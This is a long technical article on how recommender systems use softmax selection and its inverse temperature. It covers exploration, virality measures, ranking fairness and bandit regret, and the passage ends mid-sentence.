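# Softmax selection in recommender systems: the inverse temperature, exploration and exploitation, and which content goes viral

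## How a recommender turns scores into what people see

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items to show a person from a collection too large to look through. Netflix uses one to suggest films, and Amazon uses one to suggest products. On TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X (formerly Twitter), recommenders fill the feed, the scrolling list of posts or videos that users see when they open the app. A user sees at most a few dozen items per visit, so almost all uploads reach only a tiny share of users.

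A recommender system gives each item a score, which estimates how well the item will do with a particular user, and then uses a rule to turn the scores into a choice. Public debate about feeds focuses mostly on the scores, such as whether outrage earns too many points or whether a comment should count for more than a like, and less on the rule. The simplest rule shows the item with the highest score. Another, common in mathematical models of feeds and used on some platforms, picks an item at random, with odds that rise with its score. The softmax function sets those odds, and a single number, the inverse temperature, controls how steeply they rise.

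### One request through a feed

When a user opens the app, the system has only a fraction of a second, which is too little time to score everything on the platform. It first uses a fast, rough step to select a few hundred candidates, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. On X, the pool is a few thousand posts, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough whose author used AI to help trace the code that X published in August 2026. Some of these posts come from accounts the user follows, and others from a search for posts that resemble what the user has responded to before.

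The platform next scores each post by predicting engagement, meaning the responses it can record: likes, clicks, comments and watch time. It would rather know whether a post will keep this user coming back next year, but it can't measure that when it chooses what to show. It bases its predictions on how similar users responded to similar posts. X's model makes about sixty such predictions for every post, including the chance that this viewer will like it, reply to it, copy its link or report it. The system multiplies each predicted chance by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports the working weights that X released on 13 August: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for a copied link. X keeps adjusting these weights. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (Mick), a commentator's reading of the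 December 2026 code, gives 0.708 for a like.

The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to counts of what other people have done. A million past likes add nothing directly to a post's sum, though they may well affect the predictions.

The system then uses the scores to choose what to show. TikTok says it sorts videos by score, builds the feed from the highest down, and replaces videos that are too similar. X first adjusts the scores. For example, it reduces a second post by the same author to 62.5% of its score and a post from an account the user doesn't follow to 75%. It then picks 50 posts and shows 35, keeping the rest to replace any that a later check removes.

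Finally, the user responds, if only by scrolling past. The system logs the response and uses it to update later scores, which creates a feedback loop. The log contains responses only to items the system showed, so an item with no responses may still be one that users would like.

### A proven video and a new one

Suppose a system has two videos to recommend. It has shown the older one 1,000 times and received 100 likes, so it scores that video at 0.10. The other was uploaded a minute ago and has no viewing record, so the system gives it a conservative score of 0.05 based on its title and topic. The new video would actually be liked by 15 of every 100 viewers.

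A system that always picks the video with the top score will keep showing the older one. After 10,000 users, it will have gathered about 1,000 likes, whereas the new video would have brought 1,500. The system can't detect the mistake from those 10,000 responses, because none of them concerns the new video, whose score stays at 0.05.

Only underestimates last in this way. If the system had started the new video too high, at 0.20, it would have shown the video, logged fewer likes than predicted, and lowered the score. An underrated item never gets the showing that would correct its score. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulate a feed with a very clear case of this problem. One part of each score is the share of past showings that the user liked. The model sets this part to zero for content the feed has never shown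 that user, which is the same value it gives content the user has been shown and never liked.

The remedy is to show the new video to some people anyway. A trial on 100 users would bring about 15 likes, enough to lift its score above the older video's. If only 2 in 100 users would like the new video, the trial would lose about eight likes, compared with a possible gain of several hundred. The trial can still fail by chance. Roughly one time in ten, a video with a true rate of 15% will collect ten likes or fewer from 100 viewers and look no better than the older one. Engagement rates are also lower on real feeds. The Knight First Amendment Institute put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok. At a rate of 1%, a trial of 100 showings yields one like on average, which gives the system very little information about the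 video.

Exploitation means showing what already scores highest, and exploration means showing anything else. There is a trade-off between them because each slot used for exploration could have gone to the current top-scoring item.

The word exploration has at least three uses, and a recommender can explore in one sense without exploring in the others. It can mean selecting items with some randomness, so that those below the top appear now and then. Davidson and Ye use it in roughly this way when they call a feed with a low inverse temperature more "explorative". It can mean gathering information about items, as in the trial of the new video. It can also concern the user's interests, as when a feed shows gardening videos to someone who has only watched football, to find out whether they like gardening or perhaps to get them to like it.

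A system can gather information without choosing at random, as X's code shows. A step called "cold start exploration" in the walkthrough takes one post with fewer than 1,000 impressions, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, and lifts it to about the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. (In Mick's account of the December version, the limit on followers is 50,000, and the post goes only to people who read its language.) There is also a random version, which uses a multi-armed bandit, a method that balances trying options against using the best one so far, but X had it switched off by default in August. Conversely, a feed that picks at random but discards the responses gathers no information. And when TikTok replaces a video that is too similar to the last one, the user may discover something new whether or not any score changes as a result.

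*Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2022), the abstract of a conference talk, divides exploration slightly differently, into three kinds. "System exploration" shows users new or rarely seen items within their known interests, "user exploration" looks for new interests, and "online exploration" uses real-time responses to correct errors in the other two. The list does not include randomness as a goal, which seems right, since randomness is only one of several ways to explore. According to the abstract, exploration is the way to break a loop in which popular items keep gaining exposure and new ones stay hidden, but nobody had yet established its exact value to a recommender.

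### Greedy, epsilon-greedy and softmax

Always showing the top-scoring item is greedy selection. The smallest possible change to it is epsilon-greedy selection: show the top item almost every time, but with a small fixed probability, written ε, ignore the scores and pick any item at random. The softmax rule has no such switch between two modes. It gives every item some chance on every draw:

$$P(\text{show item } j)=\frac{e^{\alpha s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\alpha s_k}}$$

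Here $s_j$ is the score of item *j*, the sum runs over all the candidates, and α is the inverse temperature. An item's chance of appearing is proportional to the exponential of α times its score. When α is zero, every item is equally likely to appear, and as α grows, the rule approaches greedy selection.

The rules differ most in how they treat videos below the top score. For example, the proven video might score 0.10, a close rival 0.09 and a weak video 0.01.

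| Video | Score | Greedy | Epsilon-greedy (ε = 10%) | Softmax (α = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven | 0.10 | 100% | 93.3% | 50.4% |
| Close rival | 0.09 | 0% | 3.3% | 41.3% |
| Weak | 0.01 | 0% | 3.3% | 8.3% |

Epsilon-greedy gives the close rival and the weak video the same small chance, while softmax splits exposure almost evenly between the two good videos and shows the weak one much less. This is usually why softmax is chosen to model a feed, where a hard jump from "always" to "almost never" over a difference of 0.01 would look odd. Davidson and Ye used softmax in their simulation, which built on an earlier epsilon-greedy model by Rossi and colleagues. Neither rule accounts for how much evidence is behind a score, so a video that scored 0.09 over a dozen showings gets the same odds as one that scored 0.09 over a million.

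According to public descriptions of their recommenders, TikTok and X use something close to greedy selection, with corrections for variety and, on X, a reserved place for newcomers. Neither description includes a softmax draw across the whole pool of candidates, so a result about α in a simulated feed does not apply to either platform without further argument.

### What "viral" means

In everyday speech, a viral video is one that many people have suddenly seen. Researchers often use the word more narrowly, for an item that spreads from person to person like an infection, with each new viewer passing it to a few more. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay stresses this difference. A president's post may reach millions of people because they follow the president, which makes it popular but not viral in the narrower sense.

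Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2015) measured virality in the narrow sense in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*. For each item posted on Twitter, they drew a tree with the first poster at the root and a line from every later poster to the person who had most likely passed the item on. An item's structural virality is the average number of steps between all pairs of people in its tree. If one account posts a picture and 1,000 followers repost it directly, each follower is one step from the account and two steps from every other follower, so the average is just under 2. It stays just under 2 however many more followers repost the picture directly. Long chains of sharing raise the average, which reached 34 in one of the trees.

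They applied the measure to about a billion such events from July 2011 to June 2012. Only about one cascade in 4,000 contained 100 people or more. Among image and video cascades with 10,000 reposts or more, median structural virality was below 3. Petitions spread further from person to person, with a median between 7 and 8. For pictures and videos, there was essentially no correlation between a cascade's size and its structural virality. The hits that most people would have called viral owed their size mainly to one very large broadcast.

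Twitter in those years had no algorithmically ranked feed, which arrived in 2016. On a feed like TikTok's, the platform itself puts the video in front of each viewer, and nobody needs to share it. A tree of that spread would look like a broadcast, with the platform at the hub and everyone else one step away. There is an important difference from television, however, in that nobody fixes the audience in advance. The responses of early viewers change the scores that decide who sees the video next, so people can affect what strangers see without ever passing anything on. (This is popularity feedback, and it can run away with itself.)

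For such a feed, the useful sense of virality is concentration, where one item gets a very large share of all exposure or all likes, however it gets it. The most direct measure is the top item's share, which is the exposure of the most-shown item divided by the total exposure of all items. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, describes the whole distribution. It is the average gap in exposure between all pairs of items, counting each item paired with itself, divided by twice the average exposure. It is 0 when all items get the same exposure and approaches 1 when a single item out of very many gets all of it.

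Two feeds can have the same Gini coefficient but very different top-item shares. For example, ten videos might share 100 views in each feed. In the first, one video gets 55 views and the other nine get 5 each. In the second, five videos get 19 views each and five get 1 each. The Gini coefficient is 0.45 in both, but the top item's share is 55% in the first and 19% in the second. Only the first has anything like a viral hit, so a study that reports only the Gini coefficient may miss this difference.

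Attention on real platforms is uneven. A Knight First Amendment Institute essay quotes figures from 2022 showing that the top fifth of a TikTok account's videos collect 76% of its views, and that its most-viewed video gets on average 64 times as many views as its median one. On YouTube the figures are 73% and 40 times. These figures measure inequality among one account's videos, not one video's share of views across the whole platform. The essay adds that inequality seems to grow as the algorithm takes over from subscriptions and sharing. That may be so, but TikTok and YouTube differ in many ways, and comparing them can't show which part of the algorithm would be responsible.

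Scores are personal, so whether a stronger preference for high scores makes hits bigger depends on how much users' scores agree. With 1,000 users and ten videos, purely random selection gives each video about a tenth of the exposure. Greedy selection gives all of the exposure to a video that tops every user's list. But if tastes divide evenly, each video tops the lists of 100 users, and greedy selection gives the biggest hit only a tenth of the exposure, as random selection does. The size of hits also depends on how the feed changes the agreement between users' scores as likes accumulate, tastes shift and creators adjust what they make.

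## The softmax rule and what its inverse temperature does

The name "inverse temperature" comes from physics, where the softmax formula gives the probability of finding a particle in each of its possible states. Particles in a hot gas occupy many states, while nearly all the particles in a cold gas are in the states of lowest energy. In a recommender, high scores correspond to low energies, and a high temperature means a low α.

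### The odds between two items

An item's chance of appearing depends on the scores of all the candidates, because they all enter the sum in the denominator of the softmax formula. Comparing two items is easier. Divide one probability by the other and the denominator cancels:

$$\frac{P(i)}{P(j)}=e^{\alpha(s_i-s_j)}$$

So the odds between two items depend only on α and the gap between their scores. For a lead of 0.1:

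| α | Odds in favour of the leader | Leader's share if there are only two items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 7 | 2.01 | 67% |
| 14 | 4.06 | 80% |
| 20 | 7.39 | 88% |

Each further 0.1 of lead multiplies the odds by the same factor, so at α = 14 a lead of 0.2 gives odds of about 16 to 1. Adding a constant to every score does not change the odds. A video scoring 0.10 has the same odds against one scoring 0.05 as a video scoring 0.90 has against one scoring 0.85, even though 0.10 is double 0.05.

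The odds between two items also stay the same whatever else is in the pool, a property called Luce's choice axiom, which R. Duncan Luce set out in 1959. An awkward consequence for feeds is that duplicating a video can increase its total exposure. If a pool contains two videos with equal scores, each gets half of the exposure. If an exact copy of the second video is added and earns the same score, each of the three gets a third, so the second video and its copy together get two thirds. Under greedy selection, a copy of a lower-scoring video gets no exposure.

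With two items, the leader's share is an S-shaped (logistic) function of its lead in score, and α sets how steep the curve is in the middle. Reverdy and Leonard (2015), in *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions*, use this relationship to estimate α from people's choices, and the same arithmetic applies to a feed. If an item with a lead of 0.1 wins 80 of 100 draws, the odds are 4 to 1 and the best estimate of α is ln 4 ÷ 0.1, or about 14. The method needs the scores as well as the choices, and people observing a feed from outside usually have only the choices. It also fails if all the scores are equal, because every α then gives the same even split.

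### What happens to the runner-up

If the scores are fixed, raising α always increases the top item's share for a given user. Items just below it can gain exposure at first and then lose it. A small rise in α increases an item's exposure if its score is above the average score of what the user currently sees, and reduces it if its score is below. That average rises with α, so it passes the lower items' scores one by one.

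In the earlier example, the close rival scores 0.09, the proven video 0.10 and the weak one 0.01. The rival's share is 33% at α = 0, peaks at 41% near α = 23, then falls to 27% at α = 100 and below 1% at α = 500.

This matters for virality because one video can be everyone's second choice. Suppose an audience divides into ten equal groups. Each group has its own favourite, which scores 0.10 with that group and 0.01 with everyone else, and all ten groups share a second choice that scores 0.09. At α = 0, each of the eleven videos gets 9% of the exposure. At α = 47, the shared second choice gets about 36%. Under greedy selection it gets nothing, and the ten favourites tie for the top with 10% each. The top video's share therefore rises and then falls as α increases, even with no popularity feedback and no change in anyone's score.

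### The units of α

Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as multiplying α by ten, because only the product of the two enters the formula. An α of 14 on scores that run from 0 to 1 is equivalent to an α of 0.14 on scores that run from 0 to 100. If a platform doubled all its engagement weights, every user would see the same posts as before under greedy selection, but under softmax the change would have the same effect as doubling α.

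Values of α from different systems are therefore comparable only if the scores are on the same scale. A better measure of how random a feed is would be α times the typical gap between the scores of good candidates. If that product is well below 1, the feed chooses those candidates with almost equal probability. If it is 5 or more, the top candidate is at least 148 times as likely to be chosen as any one of the others.

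Scores can also change scale while a system is running. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) describes simulations in which a user's tastes are a list of numbers that can grow or shrink over time, and the scores grow and shrink with them. With a fixed α, the feed would become greedier whenever tastes grew stronger, so the researchers divide their parameter by the overall size of the estimated tastes. They call this parameter, β, the temperature, but it multiplies the scores, so it is an inverse temperature.

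### The size of the catalogue

The odds between two items ignore the rest of the pool, but an item's share does not. If one item leads *n* rivals by the same margin *d*, its share is

$$P(\text{leader})=\frac{e^{\alpha d}}{e^{\alpha d}+n}$$

With a lead of 0.5, which is very large on a scale from 0 to 1, the share comes out as follows:

| α | 20 rivals | 1,000 rivals | 1,000,000 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
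| 2 | 12% | 0.3% | 0.0003% |
| 7 | 62% | 3.2% | 0.003% |
| 14 | 98% | 52% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 96% | 2.2% |

At α = 14, an item that the system scores half a point above each of its rivals appears almost every time against 20 rivals, but only about once in 900 draws against a million. Each of the million rivals is less than a thousandth as likely to appear as the top item, but together they take 99.9% of the exposure.

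One remedy is to raise α. A modest increase is enough, because the α needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rivals. An α of about 36 would restore the leader's 98% share against a million rivals. But the right value would change every time the catalogue grew. The other remedy, called top-*k* truncation, is to apply softmax only to the *k* highest-scoring items. The leader's share then depends on *k*, however many items are on the platform. Real feeds narrow the pool to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates before they score anything carefully, so a softmax rule at that stage would work on a truncated list anyway.

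Truncation prevents any item below the cut from appearing. If the underrated new video from the earlier example ranks 5,000th and the cut is at 100, the video will never be shown, however low α is. An α that works well in a simulation with 20 or 100 items is therefore weak evidence of what will work for a catalogue of millions, unless the simulated list represents the items left after truncation.

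### Why softmax and not some other random rule

Plenty of other formulas would favour high scores while leaving some room for chance. The usual argument for softmax is that it gives the most even spread of exposure for a given average score. Entropy measures the spread:

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j$$

The entropy *H* is zero when one item appears every time and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of items, when all are equally likely. Raising *e* to the power *H* gives an effective number of items, which is easier to picture.

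For the same three videos at α = 20, the average score of what users see is 0.0884 and the effective number of videos is 2.5. Epsilon-greedy selection reaches the same average score if it picks at random 35% of the time, but its effective number is only 2.0. Its random picks go to the weak video as often as to the close rival, so it lowers the average score more for the same amount of variety.

Curmei and colleagues prove the general result, which they trace to the physicist Edwin Jaynes in 1957: among all ways of choosing from a fixed set of items with a given minimum expected score, some softmax rule has the greatest entropy. The proof is short. We look for the probabilities that maximise *H* under two constraints, that they add up to 1 and that the expected score equals some target *a*. The standard method is to attach a multiplier to each constraint and add them to the objective:

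$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j+\lambda\Big(\sum_j p_j-1\Big)+\mu\Big(\sum_j p_j s_j-a\Big)$$

At the maximum, a tiny change in any $p_j$ must leave this expression unchanged, so its derivative is zero:

$$-\ln p_j-1+\lambda+\mu s_j=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_j=e^{\lambda-1}\,e^{\mu s_j}$$

The factor $e^{\lambda-1}$ is the same for every item and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. What remains is the softmax rule with α = μ. Entropy has a single peak under these constraints, so no other solution can beat this one. (Where the printed proof first lists the constraints, it swaps their two values, but the later steps have them right.)

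The proof also shows that α is the rate at which entropy rises as the system gives up expected score. At α = 20, giving up 0.001 of expected score adds about 0.02 of entropy. Softmax is also the rule that maximises the expected score plus 1/α times the entropy, so choosing α means deciding how much weight to give variety.

Entropy may not be the right measure of variety. It counts ten nearly identical football clips as ten different items, though a user might well find more variety in three videos about three subjects. The theorem also takes the scores as given, so it does not establish that softmax keeps regret low for a system that is still learning them. Curmei and colleagues show that the result fails once recommendations change the user's tastes.

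### Adding noise and taking the top score

A computer can apply the softmax rule without calculating the probabilities. For each item, it draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and converts it into *G* = −ln(−ln *U*), which has a Gumbel distribution. It then adds *G*/α to the item's score and shows the item with the highest total. This procedure is called the Gumbel-max trick (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019, *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*).

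Suppose α is 20, the proven video draws *U* = 0.3 and the close rival draws *U* = 0.8. The noise is −0.009 for the proven video and +0.075 for the rival. Their totals are 0.091 and 0.165, so the rival wins this time.

Picking the highest total is the same as picking the item with the smallest value of −ln *U* divided by exp(α × score). The quantity −ln *U* behaves like the waiting time for a random event, such as the decay of a radioactive atom. Dividing it by exp(α × score) multiplies the event's rate by that factor, and the item whose event happens first is picked. The chance that a particular item's event happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

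Softmax is therefore greedy selection on scores with random errors added. The errors have a standard deviation of 1.28/α, which is about 0.64 at α = 2, 0.09 at α = 14 and 0.06 at α = 20. If good candidates typically differ by 0.01, their order will be nearly random at α = 14. The errors must be independent across items and draws. If a system consistently scores a new video 0.10 too low, that error is systematic, and repeated draws will not average it out.

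### Popularity raised to a power

Some systems and models score items by their popularity. If the score is the logarithm of an item's number of likes, *n*, the softmax weight becomes

$$e^{\alpha\ln n}=n^{\alpha}$$

This is a power law, with α as the exponent. At α = 1, exposure is proportional to likes, so a video with three likes is chosen over a video with one like 75% of the time. At α = 2 the figure is 90%, and at α = 0.5 it is 63%.

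Taking logarithms also removes the problem of units. Only the ratio of two like counts matters, so 100 likes against 50 gives the same odds as 10,000 against 5,000, and an exponent from one platform means the same on another. With softmax on raw counts, the odds depend on the difference, which is 50 likes in the first case and 5,000 in the second. Even a tiny α would then produce greedy selection once the platform had grown large enough. The phrase "softmax over popularity" in a paper could refer to either version.

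Under the power law, a new item with no likes has a weight of zero at any α above zero, so it never appears and never gets a like. Starting every item with one like avoids this.

### From one item to a whole list

A feed usually needs a list, and showing the same post twice would be a waste. The natural extension is to draw the first item by softmax, take it out of the pool, draw the second by softmax from what remains, and so on. This is the Plackett-Luce model. The chance of a particular ordering is the product of the chances at each step:

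$$P(j_1,j_2,\ldots,j_k)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{e^{\alpha s_{j_i}}}{\sum_{l\ \text{not yet placed}}e^{\alpha s_l}}$$

The Gumbel trick also works for selecting several items. Kool and colleagues prove that sorting the noisy scores once and taking the top *k* gives exactly the same odds as drawing one item at a time. They used it to produce several different translations of the same sentence. Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021) survey many other variants across machine learning in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions*.

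A longer list spreads exposure more evenly at the same α. With the three videos at α = 20, the weak one gets 8% of the draws for a single slot. If the feed has two slots, it appears in one of them 23% of the time, while the proven video appears 90% of the time and the close rival 87%. With three slots, all three always appear. An item that can appear only once in a list of *k* takes at most 1/*k* of the slots. On a list of 35 posts that is under 3%, even for a post that appears in every user's feed. This limit doesn't depend on α, so a simulated feed that shows one item at a time can give its top item a far larger share than a list can.

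Small changes in scores also have only small effects on softmax rankings. Under greedy selection, a change of 0.001 can swap the first and second items for every user. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026) proves that under Plackett-Luce, if no score changes by more than δ, the changes in all the items' shares of exposure add up to at most α√(*m* − 1) × δ, where *m* is the number of items. With ten items, α = 2 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.06. The limit rises with α because the rule gets closer to greedy selection.

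This smoothness makes the model useful for training. A program that learns by making small adjustments gets no guidance from a sorted list, because almost all small adjustments leave the order unchanged and the rest change it abruptly. Under Plackett-Luce, every adjustment changes the odds a little. Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank*, found that Oosterhuis's earlier fast method for training such models became unstable in long runs. Their replacement scored 0.481 on a standard measure of ranking quality, against at most 0.463 for the old method. Their formula has no α, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, but the network can still make the ranking less random by producing scores on a larger scale.

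### Trading relevance for equal exposure

Most of the direct evidence on varying α in a ranking comes from research on fairness to the people whose work is ranked. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) starts from the principle that items of equal relevance should get equal exposure. A fixed ranking can't satisfy this principle, because if two films suit a user equally well, one still has to come first, and users look at the first place more than the second.

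They measure a film's exposure as the chance that a user looks far enough down the list to see it. In their experiments, each place gets half as much attention as the one above it. The two films would then have exposures of 1 and 0.5 in a fixed order, or 0.75 each if the system chose the order by tossing a coin. The coin toss doesn't make the recommendations worse, since both films are equally good. They get worse when randomness puts unsuitable films above suitable ones.

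Diaz and colleagues tested this on 440 sets of search results submitted to a 2004 competition and on recommendations from two systems trained on 25 million film ratings. They used Plackett-Luce to draw 50 random reorderings of the top 100 items in each ranking, weighting each item by its original score raised to the power α. This is the power law again, so their α multiplies the logarithm of the score. For comparison, they also swapped random pairs of items in the rankings without regard to score.

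Lowering α made exposure more equal but moved some of it to irrelevant items. At every level of inequality, Plackett-Luce gave relevant items more exposure than random swapping did, as one would expect, because low scores keep poor items low in the ranking even when α is small. The researchers then trained a neural network directly for the trade-off they wanted, on a separate set of ten thousand search queries. On a measure of the whole trade-off, it did 3.9% better than networks trained in the usual way and randomised afterwards. So adjusting α on an existing ranker gets most of the benefit, at least on this test.

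These experiments used stored relevance judgments, so nobody saw the random lists and no responses fed back into the scores. They measure the immediate loss from randomness, but not what the system might have learned from it.

Equal exposure within each user's feed also differs from equal exposure across all users, which is closer to the question of virality. Suppose four job seekers each see one vacancy, and all four vacancies would suit any of them. Each vacancy gets a quarter of the exposure if every person always sees a different one, but a single vacancy gets all of it if everyone always sees the same one. The two systems are equally lopsided for any single user. Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2022) developed six measures to separate such cases in *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation*, including one for each item's exposure across all users. They reranked the top 100 films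 for each of 6,040 users, with α from 8 down to 1/8 (they use a true temperature, β, from 1/8 to 8). More randomness reduced both inequality and relevance on all six measures. The measure taken user by user correlated only weakly with the others, so feeds that look balanced to each user may still concentrate exposure on a few items.

In *Towards Fair RAG* (2024), Kim and Diaz applied the same idea to systems in which a language model retrieves documents before it answers a question. They tested twelve such systems on seven tasks and found that a fairer random choice of documents often left the answers as good as before, or improved them. Their control works differently from the others. They rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, raise them to the power α, and then apply the exponential. As printed, this formula can favour one document over another by at most *e* to 1, or about 2.72 to 1.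 With 1,000 documents, the best would come first less than 0.3% of the time at any setting. The formula may be a misprint, but it makes their values of α impossible to compare with anyone else's. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) adopts their method and compares it with a blunter one, which draws about half of the list from each of two groups.

All these results are averages over many draws, and a single draw can be much worse than the average. In *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers*, Ganguly (2026) calculates how much one random reordering can change the quality of a list, which depends on how far items move and where the good ones started. One common measure scores a list as 1 divided by the position of the first relevant item, so moving that item from first place to second lowers the score by 0.5, while moving it from tenth to eleventh lowers it by 0.009. The risk is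 therefore greatest for lists that were already good. Ganguly's formulas replace Plackett-Luce with a simpler pattern of random movement, but their predictions were close to the changes he measured in rankings from a 2022 competition.

Some purposes require every list to be balanced, and α helps little with that. Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026), in *Scoring Is Not Enough*, measured the imbalance between two groups within each list, so that lists tilted in opposite directions could not cancel out. They prove that for some collections of items, no method that scores items separately and then sorts them, with or without random noise, achieves the best possible compromise between relevance and balance. This is because balance depends on which items appear together, which separate scores can't take into account. In their simulation, a trained Plackett-Luce model did no better than the best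 fixed scores. A search that built the list place by place, keeping the four most promising partial lists at each step, came much closer to the ideal. Their objection matters less when exposure adds up over millions of requests, as it does when a video goes viral, because lists tilted in opposite directions then cancel out.

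## When random selection teaches the system something

A recommender has to learn which items are good while showing them to people. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and can learn about a machine only by playing it. In a feed, the machines are items, a play is a showing and a payout is a like. The standard version gives each item a fixed like rate that is the same for every viewer, so it leaves out personal taste, ageing posts and popularity feedback.

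### Regret

Take two videos, one that 10% of viewers like and one that 15% like, and suppose the system knows neither rate. Every showing of the first video loses 0.05 likes on average. Regret is the sum of these losses. After *T* showings it is

$$R_T=\sum_i \Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[N_i(T)]$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between item *i*'s like rate and the best item's, and $\mathbb{E}[N_i(T)]$ is the expected number of times the system has shown item *i*.

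A system stuck on the worse video would lose 50,000 likes over a million showings. Even with exactly correct scores, softmax with α fixed at 20 would show the worse video 27% of the time and lose about 13,400 likes. Both losses double when the number of showings doubles.

A better rule makes mistakes less and less often, so its regret grows only with the logarithm of *T*. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret can't grow more slowly than this in the long run under any rule that works well on all such problems. *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Kuleshov and Precup, 2014) gives the formula for the fewest showings that each inferior item must receive. For these two videos and a million showings, it comes to about 1,270 showings of the worse one, or 63 lost likes.

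### The same average from different evidence

Because softmax ignores how much evidence is behind a score, it can treat an unlucky new video and a well-tested poor one alike.

Suppose the proven video, with 100 likes from 1,000 showings, competes with a new video that has no likes from 10 showings. At α = 20, the new video has a 12% chance of selection. A video with no likes from 10,000 showings would have the same chance, but it is almost certainly bad, and the system would learn almost nothing by showing it again. The new video may only have been unlucky, since a video that 15% of viewers like will get no likes from its first ten showings about one time in five.

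No single α suits both well-tested videos and those with little data. A low α wastes exposure on videos that have already tested poorly, and a high α drops videos whose early results were poor by chance. One compromise is to start with a low α and raise it as evidence comes in.

### Raising α too slowly or too fast

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, worked out how fast α can rise. (Boltzmann exploration is another name for softmax selection.) They first assume that the system already knows both like rates. With two items, the chance of showing the worse one is

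$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha\Delta}}$$

Regret stays logarithmic only if this chance falls about as fast as 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of showings so far. That requires α to grow about as fast as ln(*t*Δ²)/Δ. With a gap of 0.05, α would need to be about 64 after 10,000 showings and 156 after a million. If α grows more slowly, the system wastes exposure even though it has nothing left to learn.

Their second result is about a system that does have to learn. One item always earns half a point. The other earns either a full point or nothing, but is better on average. Suppose it earns the point 60% of the time, and the system tries each item once and then sets α to 4 ln *t*.

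The better item has a 40% chance of earning nothing on its first try. Its average is then 0, half a point behind the other item's, and the odds against the system picking it at turn *t* are *t*² to 1. Its average stays at 0 until it is tried again, while α keeps rising, so its chance of being picked falls from one in 10 at turn 3 to one in 101 at turn 10 and one in 10,001 at turn 100. The chance falls so quickly that the system has a 68% probability of never trying the item again. So in 27% of all runs the system picks the worse item for ever and loses 0.1 points a turn, which makes average regret grow linearly with the number of turns.

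The proof covers every schedule that stays above *c* ln *t* from the start, for any *c* greater than 2. At exactly 2 ln *t*, the unlucky item's chance would fall as 1/*t*, and because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the system would always come back to it eventually. But 2 ln *t* grows much too slowly to separate close competitors. After a million showings α would be only 28, and a video trailing by 0.05 would still get 20% of the exposure.

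The system can avoid this problem by waiting before it raises α. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that regret stays logarithmic if the system keeps α at 1 for the first 16*eK* ln *T*/Δ² showings, where *K* is the number of items, and then switches to the fast schedule. For the two videos and a million showings, the wait would be about 480,000 showings. This method also requires the value of Δ in advance, which is part of what the system has to learn.

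The paper's theorems show that no single schedule chosen without knowing the gap keeps regret logarithmic on every problem. The abstract makes the broader claim that every monotone schedule performs badly. It also calls the repaired schedule nonmonotone, although that schedule never falls.

They also apply only to softmax over averages. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, study a method that applies the softmax formula to a set of adjustable numbers, one per item. When a viewer likes an item, the method raises that item's number and lowers each of the others in proportion to its current chance of selection, so the number for a rarely shown item barely drops. They prove that no item's chance falls faster than about 1/*t*, so the method keeps selecting every item and settles on the best one. It needs no schedule, only a small enough step size and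 no exact ties. How long it takes depends heavily on the problem and the starting point.

### Rules that use the amount of evidence

The Gumbel-max version of softmax adds noise of the same size, 1/α, to every score. As their main fix, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues propose Boltzmann-Gumbel exploration, which gives each item its own noise of size $C/\sqrt{N_i}$, where $N_i$ is the number of times the system has shown it. For likes, the theory suggests *C* = ½. The noise then corresponds to an α of 2 after one showing, 20 after 100 and 200 after 10,000. This gives new items plenty of chances and makes the selection of well-tested items depend mostly on their average scores, with no need to choose a schedule for α.

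They prove two upper limits on regret for this rule. If σ measures how much single responses vary (½ is always large enough for likes), the limits grow as

$$\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0}\frac{\sigma^2\ln^2(T\Delta_i^2/\sigma^2)}{\Delta_i}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 200\,\sigma\sqrt{KT}\,\ln K$$

The first limit has one more factor of ln *T* than the regret of the best possible rule. The second limit holds for any gaps. Both are much better guides to how regret grows than to its size. For two videos and a million showings, the second limit is 98,000 likes, almost twice what the system would lose by always showing the worse video.

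They also ran a simulation with ten items and a million turns, in which the best item succeeded 51% of the time and the others 50%. When rewards were left to chance, some softmax schedules did reasonably well if their settings happened to suit the problem. They then set the best item's first 5,000 rewards to zero. Every standard softmax schedule failed to find the best item, while Boltzmann-Gumbel exploration still did well. This test shows how the rules recover from a terrible start, but it doesn't measure how often they would need to, because a losing streak that long would never happen by chance.

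Boltzmann-Gumbel exploration has a practical drawback, which is that no simple formula gives each item's chance of selection. Platforms want those chances because they make it possible to estimate from old logs how a different rule would have performed. Bian and Jun (2021), in *Maillard Sampling*, revived a rule from a 2013 PhD thesis that does have a formula:

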